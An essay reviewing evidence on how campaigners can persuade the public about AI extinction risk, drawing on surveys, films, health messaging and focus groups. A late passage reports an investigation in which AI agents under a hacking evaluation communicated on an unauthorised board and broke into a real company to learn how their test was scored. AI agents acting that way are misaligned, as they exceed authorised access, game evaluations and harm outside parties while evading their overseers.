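A campaigner on AI risk should decide what a conversation is for before starting it. Someone who doubts the danger may want information, while someone already worried probably needs help with the next step, such as finding the right petition and signing it that evening.

Participants in these experiments were paid to keep talking, and signing takes little effort. Outside a survey, getting people to start a conversation may be the hardest part. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions for Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), Zhong, Phadke and colleagues posted 49 replies from openly labelled bots in Reddit communities where people deny climate change. Deniers engaged more constructively when a reply linked to peer-reviewed evidence. But some users were hostile, and the researchers also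 had to deal with account bans.

### Using a persuasive AI to warn about AI

It would be odd for a campaigner to use a chatbot to warn people about AI. If a chatbot can change someone's mind in eight minutes, that is a reason to worry about what such machines could do. A listener who realised this might take the warning more seriously, or might feel manipulated and dismiss it.

More seriously, these models can also persuade people of falsehoods, so a chatbot's success in persuading people that AI is dangerous would not be evidence for that claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could shift belief in either direction. Participants also found the model more informative and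 collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, and came away trusting AI more. A later correction reversed the damage, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

In the 2024 experiments, the dialogues had larger effects on people who trusted generative AI more. A chatbot that warned about AI would then work best on people who trust chatbots, and if it persuaded them, they would have less reason to believe what it had told them. The company that built the model also has a stake in the answer, so a reassuring or an alarming reply could look like promotion.

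A campaigner can avoid much of this by using the model to prepare. She could ask it to play a well-informed sceptic, practise listening and replying, check its facts, and then talk to people herself. The ethics of letting a model do the persuading depend partly on what people are told about it and whether they can easily hear the other side.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, including on objections collected in advance from colleagues and AI safety researchers. One objection was that language models learn from human writing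 and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. They asked people to choose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because the bands are wide and it can only move by whole bands. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 chose a higher band the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

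The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it.) None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. A simpler explanation is that they had already heard the arguments and had little reason to change their minds. With only ten experts, the two downward moves could easily be chance.

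The share of people who agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. On average, people became more confident in their estimates of the risk, and those who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too, although the correlation was weak (0.29). Kestin and Soares take that correlation as evidence that people had genuinely revised their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could raise both the estimates and the confidence even if he was wrong.

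The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering the same questions twice or of wanting to please the speaker. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates beforehand were far higher than those AI researchers gave in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed. The study also didn't survey the audience again weeks later. Soares co-wrote both the study and the book, and Kestin, the study's other author, moderated the event.

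Most of the audience also only listened to the conversation. Kestin's prepared objections stood in for their own, and 13 minutes of questions let only a few people raise their doubts. In that respect the evening was more like a two-sided message than a conversation. The results suggest that such an event can make interested newcomers more worried, at least by the time it ends.

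## Films, news coverage and mass campaigns

The Harvard talk drew about 180 people. A television film can reach 100 million in one evening, but viewers can't ask questions, and the makers never learn what each viewer doubts. Films, news reports and advertising campaigns therefore depend on telling a story well and, if there is enough money, repeating it often.

### How stories persuade

People who are absorbed in a story want to know what happens next, which leaves them less attention for arguing with it. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". In a 2000 study, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need stricter supervision, and they marked fewer passages as ringing false. Calling the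 story fact or fiction made little difference. However, Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than causing it, so the absorbed readers may have been more sympathetic from the start.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) pooled experiments on stories and found correlations of 0.17 to 0.19 with people's beliefs, attitudes and intentions, equivalent to a *d* of a little over 0.3. This doesn't show that stories persuade better than other kinds of message.

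Stories can also make an outcome seem more likely by helping people imagine it. Before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll asked Americans to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought that result was more likely. But the effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to imagine. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A film about AI might therefore increase doubt if viewers try and fail to picture how software could kill everyone.

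### What The Day After changed

Nuclear war is the closest comparison to extinction from AI, and researchers studied one film about it in detail. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, which follows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Between 80 and 100 million Americans watched it. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons arranged viewing parties because they thought the film would win people over, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would frighten the public into disarming.

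Several teams surveyed the public:

- Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after the film, on the evening of the broadcast.
- Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards.
- Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 after it.
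- Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis, later compared national polls from the period.

| Outcome | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Views on armaments and nuclear war | Largely unchanged | Crossen and colleagues |
| Support for a nuclear freeze | Unchanged | A poll cited by Overpeck |
| Naming a nuclear issue as a main concern | More common because of the film | Miller and Quarles |
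| Importance of nuclear war compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and military involvement abroad | No link with watching the film | Miller and Quarles |
| Worrying "a lot" about nuclear war | 59% in September, 60% in December | Powell |
| Belief that one's own political actions could help prevent war | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to take part in anti-nuclear activities | Rose, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |

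The film seems to have affected how much people thought about nuclear war more than it affected what they wanted the government to do about it. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman reached a similar conclusion in 1985. French and Van Hoorn (1986) criticised the idea that half the nation had seen nuclear war and "nobody blinked", and proposed looking for effects throughout the causal chain, not only at its end.

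Public concern about nuclear issues rose modestly. Powell found that 18% of Americans named a nuclear issue as the country's top concern in a poll on 8 December, compared with an average of 9% for the year, but 52% named the economy. The film may not have caused the rise, because Soviet negotiators had also walked out of nuclear missile talks in late November.

Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers felt more passive about nuclear war after the film, thought they had less chance of surviving one and had less desire to. Yet viewers also became more willing to act, possibly because the freeze movement was already offering them something to do. Witte's model wouldn't predict this when people feel less able to achieve anything. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. The White House needed a day to count the calls it received after the film, but when Crossen and colleagues examined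 contacts with politicians and anti-nuclear groups, they found no new movement against nuclear weapons.

A campaign should therefore check what kind of worry it causes. Powell describes a 1986 study in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished two attitudes among American high-school students. Students with "nuclear concern" often worried about nuclear war and tended to be interested in politics. Those with "nuclear despair" expected humanity to be destroyed and tended to avoid politics. The two attitudes were unrelated, so a poll only about whether people worry about AI could fail to show that a campaign was making them give up.

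The panic some commentators had predicted did not happen. Overpeck reports that the hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. Researchers who telephoned parents the next night found that the film had not upset children much overall, although older children were more upset than younger ones, according to *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986).

### Why the effects are hard to measure

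People chose whether to watch *The Day After*, so differences between viewers and non-viewers may have existed beforehand rather than resulted from the film. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis that found no effect of watching it, also found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also hide a real effect. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in their whole sample, including people who had not watched, and suspect the publicity contributed. If news coverage affects non-viewers too, they are no longer a proper control group. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) reports that students who had not watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, while viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons. Steyaert suggests that discussion around the film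 had made non-viewers think about the subject too.

The film also could not have changed some answers much, because as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, according to Overpeck, and most already worried about nuclear war. The public is much less familiar with extinction from AI, so a film about it could have a larger effect.

### Both sides could use the same film

Viewers could agree that nuclear war would be horrible and still disagree about how to prevent it. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the film showed why the United States had its policy of deterrence, and Reagan made the same argument two days later. Overpeck describes two politically active families on a news programme. The family that supported a freeze thought the film would make people less complacent, while the one that supported deterrence called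 it propaganda. Crossen and colleagues found that Americans rallied behind Reagan.

A film about extinction from AI could be just as ambiguous. Some viewers might want to stop the development of powerful AI, while others might want their own country to build it before a more reckless rival does. Film-makers who want support for a particular policy would have to show how that policy could have prevented the disaster.

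Even a clear villain may not be enough to change opinion. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. William Adams, who had worked on the surveys with Crossen, asked people about the UN before and after the series. The think tank EPPC (1987) reports that 49% thought the UN was doing a good job beforehand, as did 50% of viewers afterwards.

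### The film and Ronald Reagan

The best-known claim about *The Day After* is that it changed President Reagan's mind. Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy. Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Powell quotes a telegram in which Reagan supposedly gave the film some of the credit, but the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth.

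The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but it can't show what he would have done if he hadn't seen it. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable change in Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan continued to deploy missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. He also had other reasons to negotiate later, including Gorbachev's rise to power. If the film did influence him, that would fit the idea that frightening messages work best on people who can act on them, but one case isn't enough to test that idea.

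### Did viewers need to remember a war?

Trippenbach and colleagues think the film succeeded because many people in 1983 remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But the surveys only partly support the claim that the film succeeded, and they weren't designed to test this explanation. A test would have to compare viewers who had lived through bombing with viewers of the same age who had not.

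There is reason to doubt this, since more than half of Americans in 1983 were born after the war, and few of the others had been in a bombed city. Susan Fiske's 1986 review, *Images and Risks of Nuclear War*, found that Americans pictured nuclear war abstractly, unlike survivors of Hiroshima. Wartime memories may still have helped, for instance by making the film's ruined towns more believable. Researchers could test for a similar effect by showing a film about AI to people who were harmed by an AI incident and to similar people who were not.

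### Telling people about nuclear winter

Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ran a randomised test of a much shorter message, surveying 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through Prolific (*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, 2023). Half of each sample answered questions about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, and then looked at two infographics for a minute. Everyone read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said whether they would support a nuclear strike in return.

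| Country | Supported a nuclear strike without the infographics | With the infographics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Ingram describes these differences as relative falls of 16% and 13%, which sound larger than 3 or 4 percentage points. He also says that all his results are statistically significant, but the counts don't support this for either country alone. If the infographics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time in the American sample and 15% of the time in the British one. For the two countries together the figure is about 2%, so the infographics probably had a small effect.

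The report also emphasises that support fell by about a third among voters for the governing parties. In the United States, the number of supporters fell from 96 to 66 among Democrats and rose from 62 to 65 among everyone else. Nothing about nuclear winter obviously explains this difference, so it may be chance.

The infographics also mentioned people killed directly by the explosions, so the effect may not have come from the information about nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, as Ingram told participants. His report has not been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert. But *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a summary by the campaign group World BEYOND War, describes 2018 survey experiments with a similar result, in which vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons reduced support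 for using them.

Unlike *The Day After*, Ingram's survey linked the catastrophe to one decision, a nuclear strike, which could cause the famine that people had just read about. An AI campaigner could likewise explain how a particular decision, such as releasing a system before independent tests, might lead to disaster, but should admit that the evidence for that link would be much weaker.

### Climate films

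*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film, shows climate change causing a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 Americans, 139 of whom had seen it. Of the viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more willing to act, such as by talking to politicians. The differences remained when he adjusted for characteristics such as political views, but people who already cared about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in cinemas, too few to shift national opinion much.

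Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinema-goers about The Day After Tomorrow and found that the film made them more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction. An AI film with an implausible plot could likewise make people worry about AI while giving them a reason to dismiss the risk of extinction.

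*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, may have changed people's behaviour temporarily. Grant Jacobsen (2011) found that purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, rose by about 50% in areas near cinemas that showed the film. There was little sign that the new buyers renewed their purchases a year later.

### Repetition, money and a telephone number

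The evidence for anti-smoking campaigns is stronger, because they repeat their messages for months and smokers can act on them. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched Tips From Former Smokers, a series of advertisements in which real people showed what smoking had done to them. In one, Terrie Hall, who had lost her larynx to cancer, got ready for her day by putting in her false teeth, putting on a wig and covering the hole in her throat. Many of the advertisements gave a free phone number for help with quitting.

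The first campaign lasted 12 weeks and cost about $54 million. Tim McAfee and colleagues (2013) surveyed smokers before and after it. The share who had tried to quit in the previous three months rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, and calls to the quit line were more than double those in the same period a year earlier. Because most attempts to quit fail, far fewer people stopped smoking for good. The campaign was national and had no control group, but the sharp rise in calls suggests that it caused at least part of the change.

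The CDC also tested repetition in 2013 by randomly choosing some local television markets to receive extra advertising on top of the national campaign. About 39% of smokers in those markets tried to quit, compared with 35% elsewhere. This is unusually good evidence that spending more on a campaign can change behaviour, and it comes from real broadcasts rather than a survey in which people are paid to watch.

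The nuclear campaigns of 1983 tried to provide a similar next step. The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced nuclear winter to the public in the magazine *Parade*, with a box headed "Something you can do" that asked readers to write to the American and Soviet leaders. After *The Day After*, freeze groups advertised a telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR, where callers could order a kit on writing to Congress and joining local groups. Powell thinks these requests seemed tiny beside the threat. A letter to a president is one of thousands, whereas a quit line can help a smoker with the habit that endangers them.

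An AI campaign could connect callers to their own representative while a bill was under discussion, and count the calls. It would still lack the quit line's main advantage, that a caller can benefit even if nobody else calls. It would also need enough money to repeat its message, since a single documentary or a week of headlines is no substitute for repetition.

### Early tests of articles and videos about AI

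In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory tested news articles and videos about extinction from AI. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific and ran ten surveys of 50 people, each with a different article or video. Before and after reading or watching, participants ranked three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up.

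By that measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test on 350 Americans with seven new items, again with 50 people for each. It also asked how concerned they were, from 0 to 10:

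| Item | Awareness rose in | Rise in estimated chance of extinction, in points | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | About 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | About 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | About 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |
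| Fox News article | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, since over 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time to some degree, compared with just under 60% for Fox News. But the items differed in length, argument and speaker too, and 50 people are too few to rank the items reliably. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, so regular Fox viewers might have responded quite differently to the Fox items.

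Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same questions minutes after an article or video about the danger of AI, so some probably named AI because it was on their minds or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, in the first study, awareness did not rise in 60% of participants on average. The Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted. It also campaigns on the issue, and its founder, Barten, co-wrote one of the articles, although that article was among the least effective at raising estimates.

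Outside a survey, readers can ignore news items about AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that American and international news covered several prominent warnings in 2023, including the extinction statement, but Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches are an imperfect measure because someone can read a warning and worry about it without searching for more.

The 2025 and 2026 books and films about AI risk also need testing outside such surveys. The Harvard audience survey measured reactions to a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not the effect of reading the book. A publisher could give copies to a random half of a group of volunteers and question everyone a few months later, including recipients who never opened the book. Excluding those recipients would recreate the problem with *The Day After*, where the people who chose to watch already differed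 from those who did not.

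## Starting from present harms or from extinction

Many campaigners now think a film or advertisement about AI risk should start with something people already worry about, such as their jobs or their children, and only then move on to extinction. Climate campaigners did this first when they talked less about temperatures in 2100 and more about the exhaust fumes people breathe today.

### What health did for climate messages

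Burning coal releases soot, which damages people's lungs, and carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. Closing a coal plant to limit warming therefore also protects people's lungs, and this additional advantage is called a co-benefit. A co-benefits message leads with the advantage that feels closer. A voter can support the closure to protect her child's lungs, and it will limit warming whether or not she cares about the climate.

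Chan, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, reviewed 54 studies of such messages, with 183,486 participants. In one, by Petrovic and colleagues, conservatives were more likely to support climate policies after reading about air pollution as a health problem than as an environmental one. Liberals showed no such difference. In another, Dasandi and colleagues showed people in five countries pairs of climate messages and asked which made them more supportive of climate policy. According to *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, messages about health and messages about the environment both did better than those about the economy or migration.

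In nine experiments reviewed by Chan and colleagues, some people received a health message and others an environmental one. Support for policy was higher after the health message in five experiments and no different in four. The health message did worse in four randomised trials that recorded political action, such as clicking a link to sign a petition. It made no difference in two, and in the other two people acted less often than after an ordinary climate message. Health messages about air pollution did get people to protect themselves, for instance by checking the air quality, so health messages seem better at prompting self-protection than political action.

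This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because none of the 44 randomised trials met all five of the review's quality criteria, often because the papers left out details of the method. The approach also works only if one remedy deals with both problems. A filter on a chimney removes soot but lets the carbon dioxide through, so a health campaign that won filters instead of closures would do nothing for the climate. AI campaigners who start from present harms likewise need remedies that also reduce the risk of extinction.

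### The case for jobs and children

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues made the best-known case for starting from present harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and believe AI could cause human extinction. They argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide it, and technology companies have more lobbyists than their critics do. Campaigners therefore need voters to care about AI, and the quickest way is to connect it to issues they already care about.

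The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous warnings about extinction. Searches rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

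A later American poll shows that believing AI is likely to cause human extinction can have little effect on people's priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters held this belief, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The poll ended in early June, before that summer's incidents.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested messages on 1,063 Americans with maximum difference scaling, a method from market research. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw four messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone did this 15 times, and so saw each message about three times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

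(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If a message appeared 100 times, and people chose it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, it would score 0.25. The method is useful because it makes people choose between messages. When people rate messages one by one, they often give them all high marks.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people, so perhaps participants were put off more by the difficulty of picturing how an existential catastrophe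 would happen than by its size.

However, the ranking only compares the six themes with each other, and doesn't show how many of them would persuade people, if any. The test had no control group and didn't record whether anyone signed or phoned. It also relied on people's own judgement of what would move them, which can be wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial with 350,000 people in which urgent messages worked better than the gentle ones people had said they would prefer.

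Worry about jobs, in particular, may not lead to political action. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. In a three-country survey, Battiston and colleagues found that a pessimistic statement about AI and jobs increased demand for government intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

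Trippenbach and colleagues are also campaigners, and their organisations benefit if people believe better messages can mobilise the public. But they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction come last.

A British trial supports them on extinction but not on jobs. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes how Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on various AI harms after reading about them. On an index where the top theme, environmental harm, scored 100, jobs scored 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores show only the order of the themes, so extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Because the trial was randomised, it is better evidence than a ranking for the claim that extinction is a poor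 subject for mobilising the public.

The post's author thinks data centres move people to act because the harm is specific, local and something people can fight. He contrasts a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures, with a London protest about extinction risk that drew about 300 people. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest.

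### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Another reason some critics want campaigners to stop talking about extinction is that they think it draws attention away from people AI is already harming, for instance through biased decisions or faked pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

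Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. In the first experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were and how much each would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

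The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could be due to chance, given how many outcomes Hoes and Gilardi tested. People in every group of the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

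One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and repeated the question. The title therefore slightly overstates the results, but a large distraction effect looks unlikely, at least in the minutes after reading a few headlines.

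The experiments can't fully settle the critics' complaint, because legislators and funders also have limited attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still influence which research gets funded and which harms regulators pursue. A minister who spends a year on a summit about catastrophic risk has less time for biased hiring software, even if voters are as worried about that software as before.

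The message test and these experiments answer different questions about talking about extinction, so their results can both be true. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which subject people find most compelling when several compete, which matters to a campaigner with room for only one. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people who hear about extinction become less concerned about everything else. Extinction could be the least compelling subject for a petition without reducing people's concern about jobs.

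Neither team tested the approach that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, which is to use people's worry about jobs or children to build support for rules against catastrophe. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a message about present harms, a message about extinction, or both in either order, and then asking everyone whether they support rules for the most powerful AI systems.

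### The dial tests and the Hugging Face incident

The closest thing to such a test comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of dial tests, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they respond to well or badly. The script in these tests began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

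In the first round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of what had happened at Hugging Face.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated that incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test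 was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Most participants in the dial tests had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" in which people who might have dismissed future risks as scaremongering now found them plausible. The availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, may explain this, since campaigners had few examples to offer before that summer.

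The evidence is weak, though. Engagious gives no number of participants and no dial scores, and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The second script also dropped the executives, so conservatives may have responded better because they were no longer being asked to trust Sam Altman. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants in the second round brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Yampolskiy's list of good practices includes leaving science fiction out, but admitting the resemblance may be wiser when the audience is already thinking of it.

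Campaigners who cite the incident should say that AI agents escaped the limits of a test and attacked a company, and that the people in charge did not stop them in time. This is good evidence against the claim that developers have their systems under control. It is much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction, because the agents attacked a computer system to learn about a test and did not try to hurt anyone. A message that goes straight from the incident to extinction leaves out most of the argument, and listeners who later learn of METR's conclusion may feel that the campaigner exaggerated.

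The first round also produced a result that matters for the choice of opening. Participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off their AI in a crisis.
- The United States would restrict exports of AI chips more tightly.
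- States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

If voters in general feel the same way, a campaigner who wants mandatory testing doesn't have to convince them that AI could kill everyone. But approving of a rule in a focus group requires no sacrifice. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, although most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

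### When the public wins the wrong law

Suppose a campaign about children and chatbots succeeds, and the government sets a minimum age for using AI companions. Parents may be pleased, but companies can go on building the more powerful systems that some people fear could cause extinction. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with AI and turn to something else.

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise the danger, but argue that public pressure over many separate harms creates "policy demand", which experts and officials can direct towards rules that also apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about dirty air, disappearing wildlife and energy supply merged into environmental policy. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself and a system that escapes its developers might both justify requiring independent tests and incident reporting.

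The reply works for some rules and not for others. The last column below is a rough judgement.

| Rule | Present harm that could prompt it | Would it reduce the risk of extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age for AI companions | Harm to children | Hardly |
| Grants for retraining | Lost jobs | No |
| Local vetoes on data centres | Electricity bills, water use, noise | Little, if companies build elsewhere |
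| Duty to report serious incidents | Harm to users, hacking | Possibly, if it covers incidents during testing |
| Independent tests before release | Unsafe products | Possibly, if testers look for catastrophic abilities |
| Liability for damage | Injured users | Somewhat, though no company could pay for a global catastrophe |

The wording of a law makes a large difference to what it covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. A campaign that starts from present harms therefore needs people who follow the drafting of the bill closely. They should probably decide which clauses matter before the public campaign begins, because the law will be harder to reopen once its supporters are celebrating it.

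*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After a girl named Molly Russell died, her father publicised the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament eventually passed a law that went far beyond her case, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The law has survived a petition for repeal with more than half a million signatures, which the paper attributes to cross-party support for child safety.

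This shows that a law prompted by one kind of harm can later grow. But it grew to cover more harm to internet users, and preventing extinction is a much bigger step. The author admits that the step to rules for the most powerful AI is "unproven". He also mentions that in 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, one that makes the leading AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators can evidently pass both kinds of law, but the timing doesn't show that the chatbot law helped the other one pass. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes how activists won city bans on facial recognition, but argues that protests like these have yet to grow into a movement about the wider risks of AI.

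The choice of opening may also depend on the audience. The same forum post says that ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures by talking to them about catastrophic risk. Legislators, unlike most voters, can act on such a warning. Campaigners could discuss extinction with legislators and present harms with voters, as long as they don't hide either conversation from the other group.

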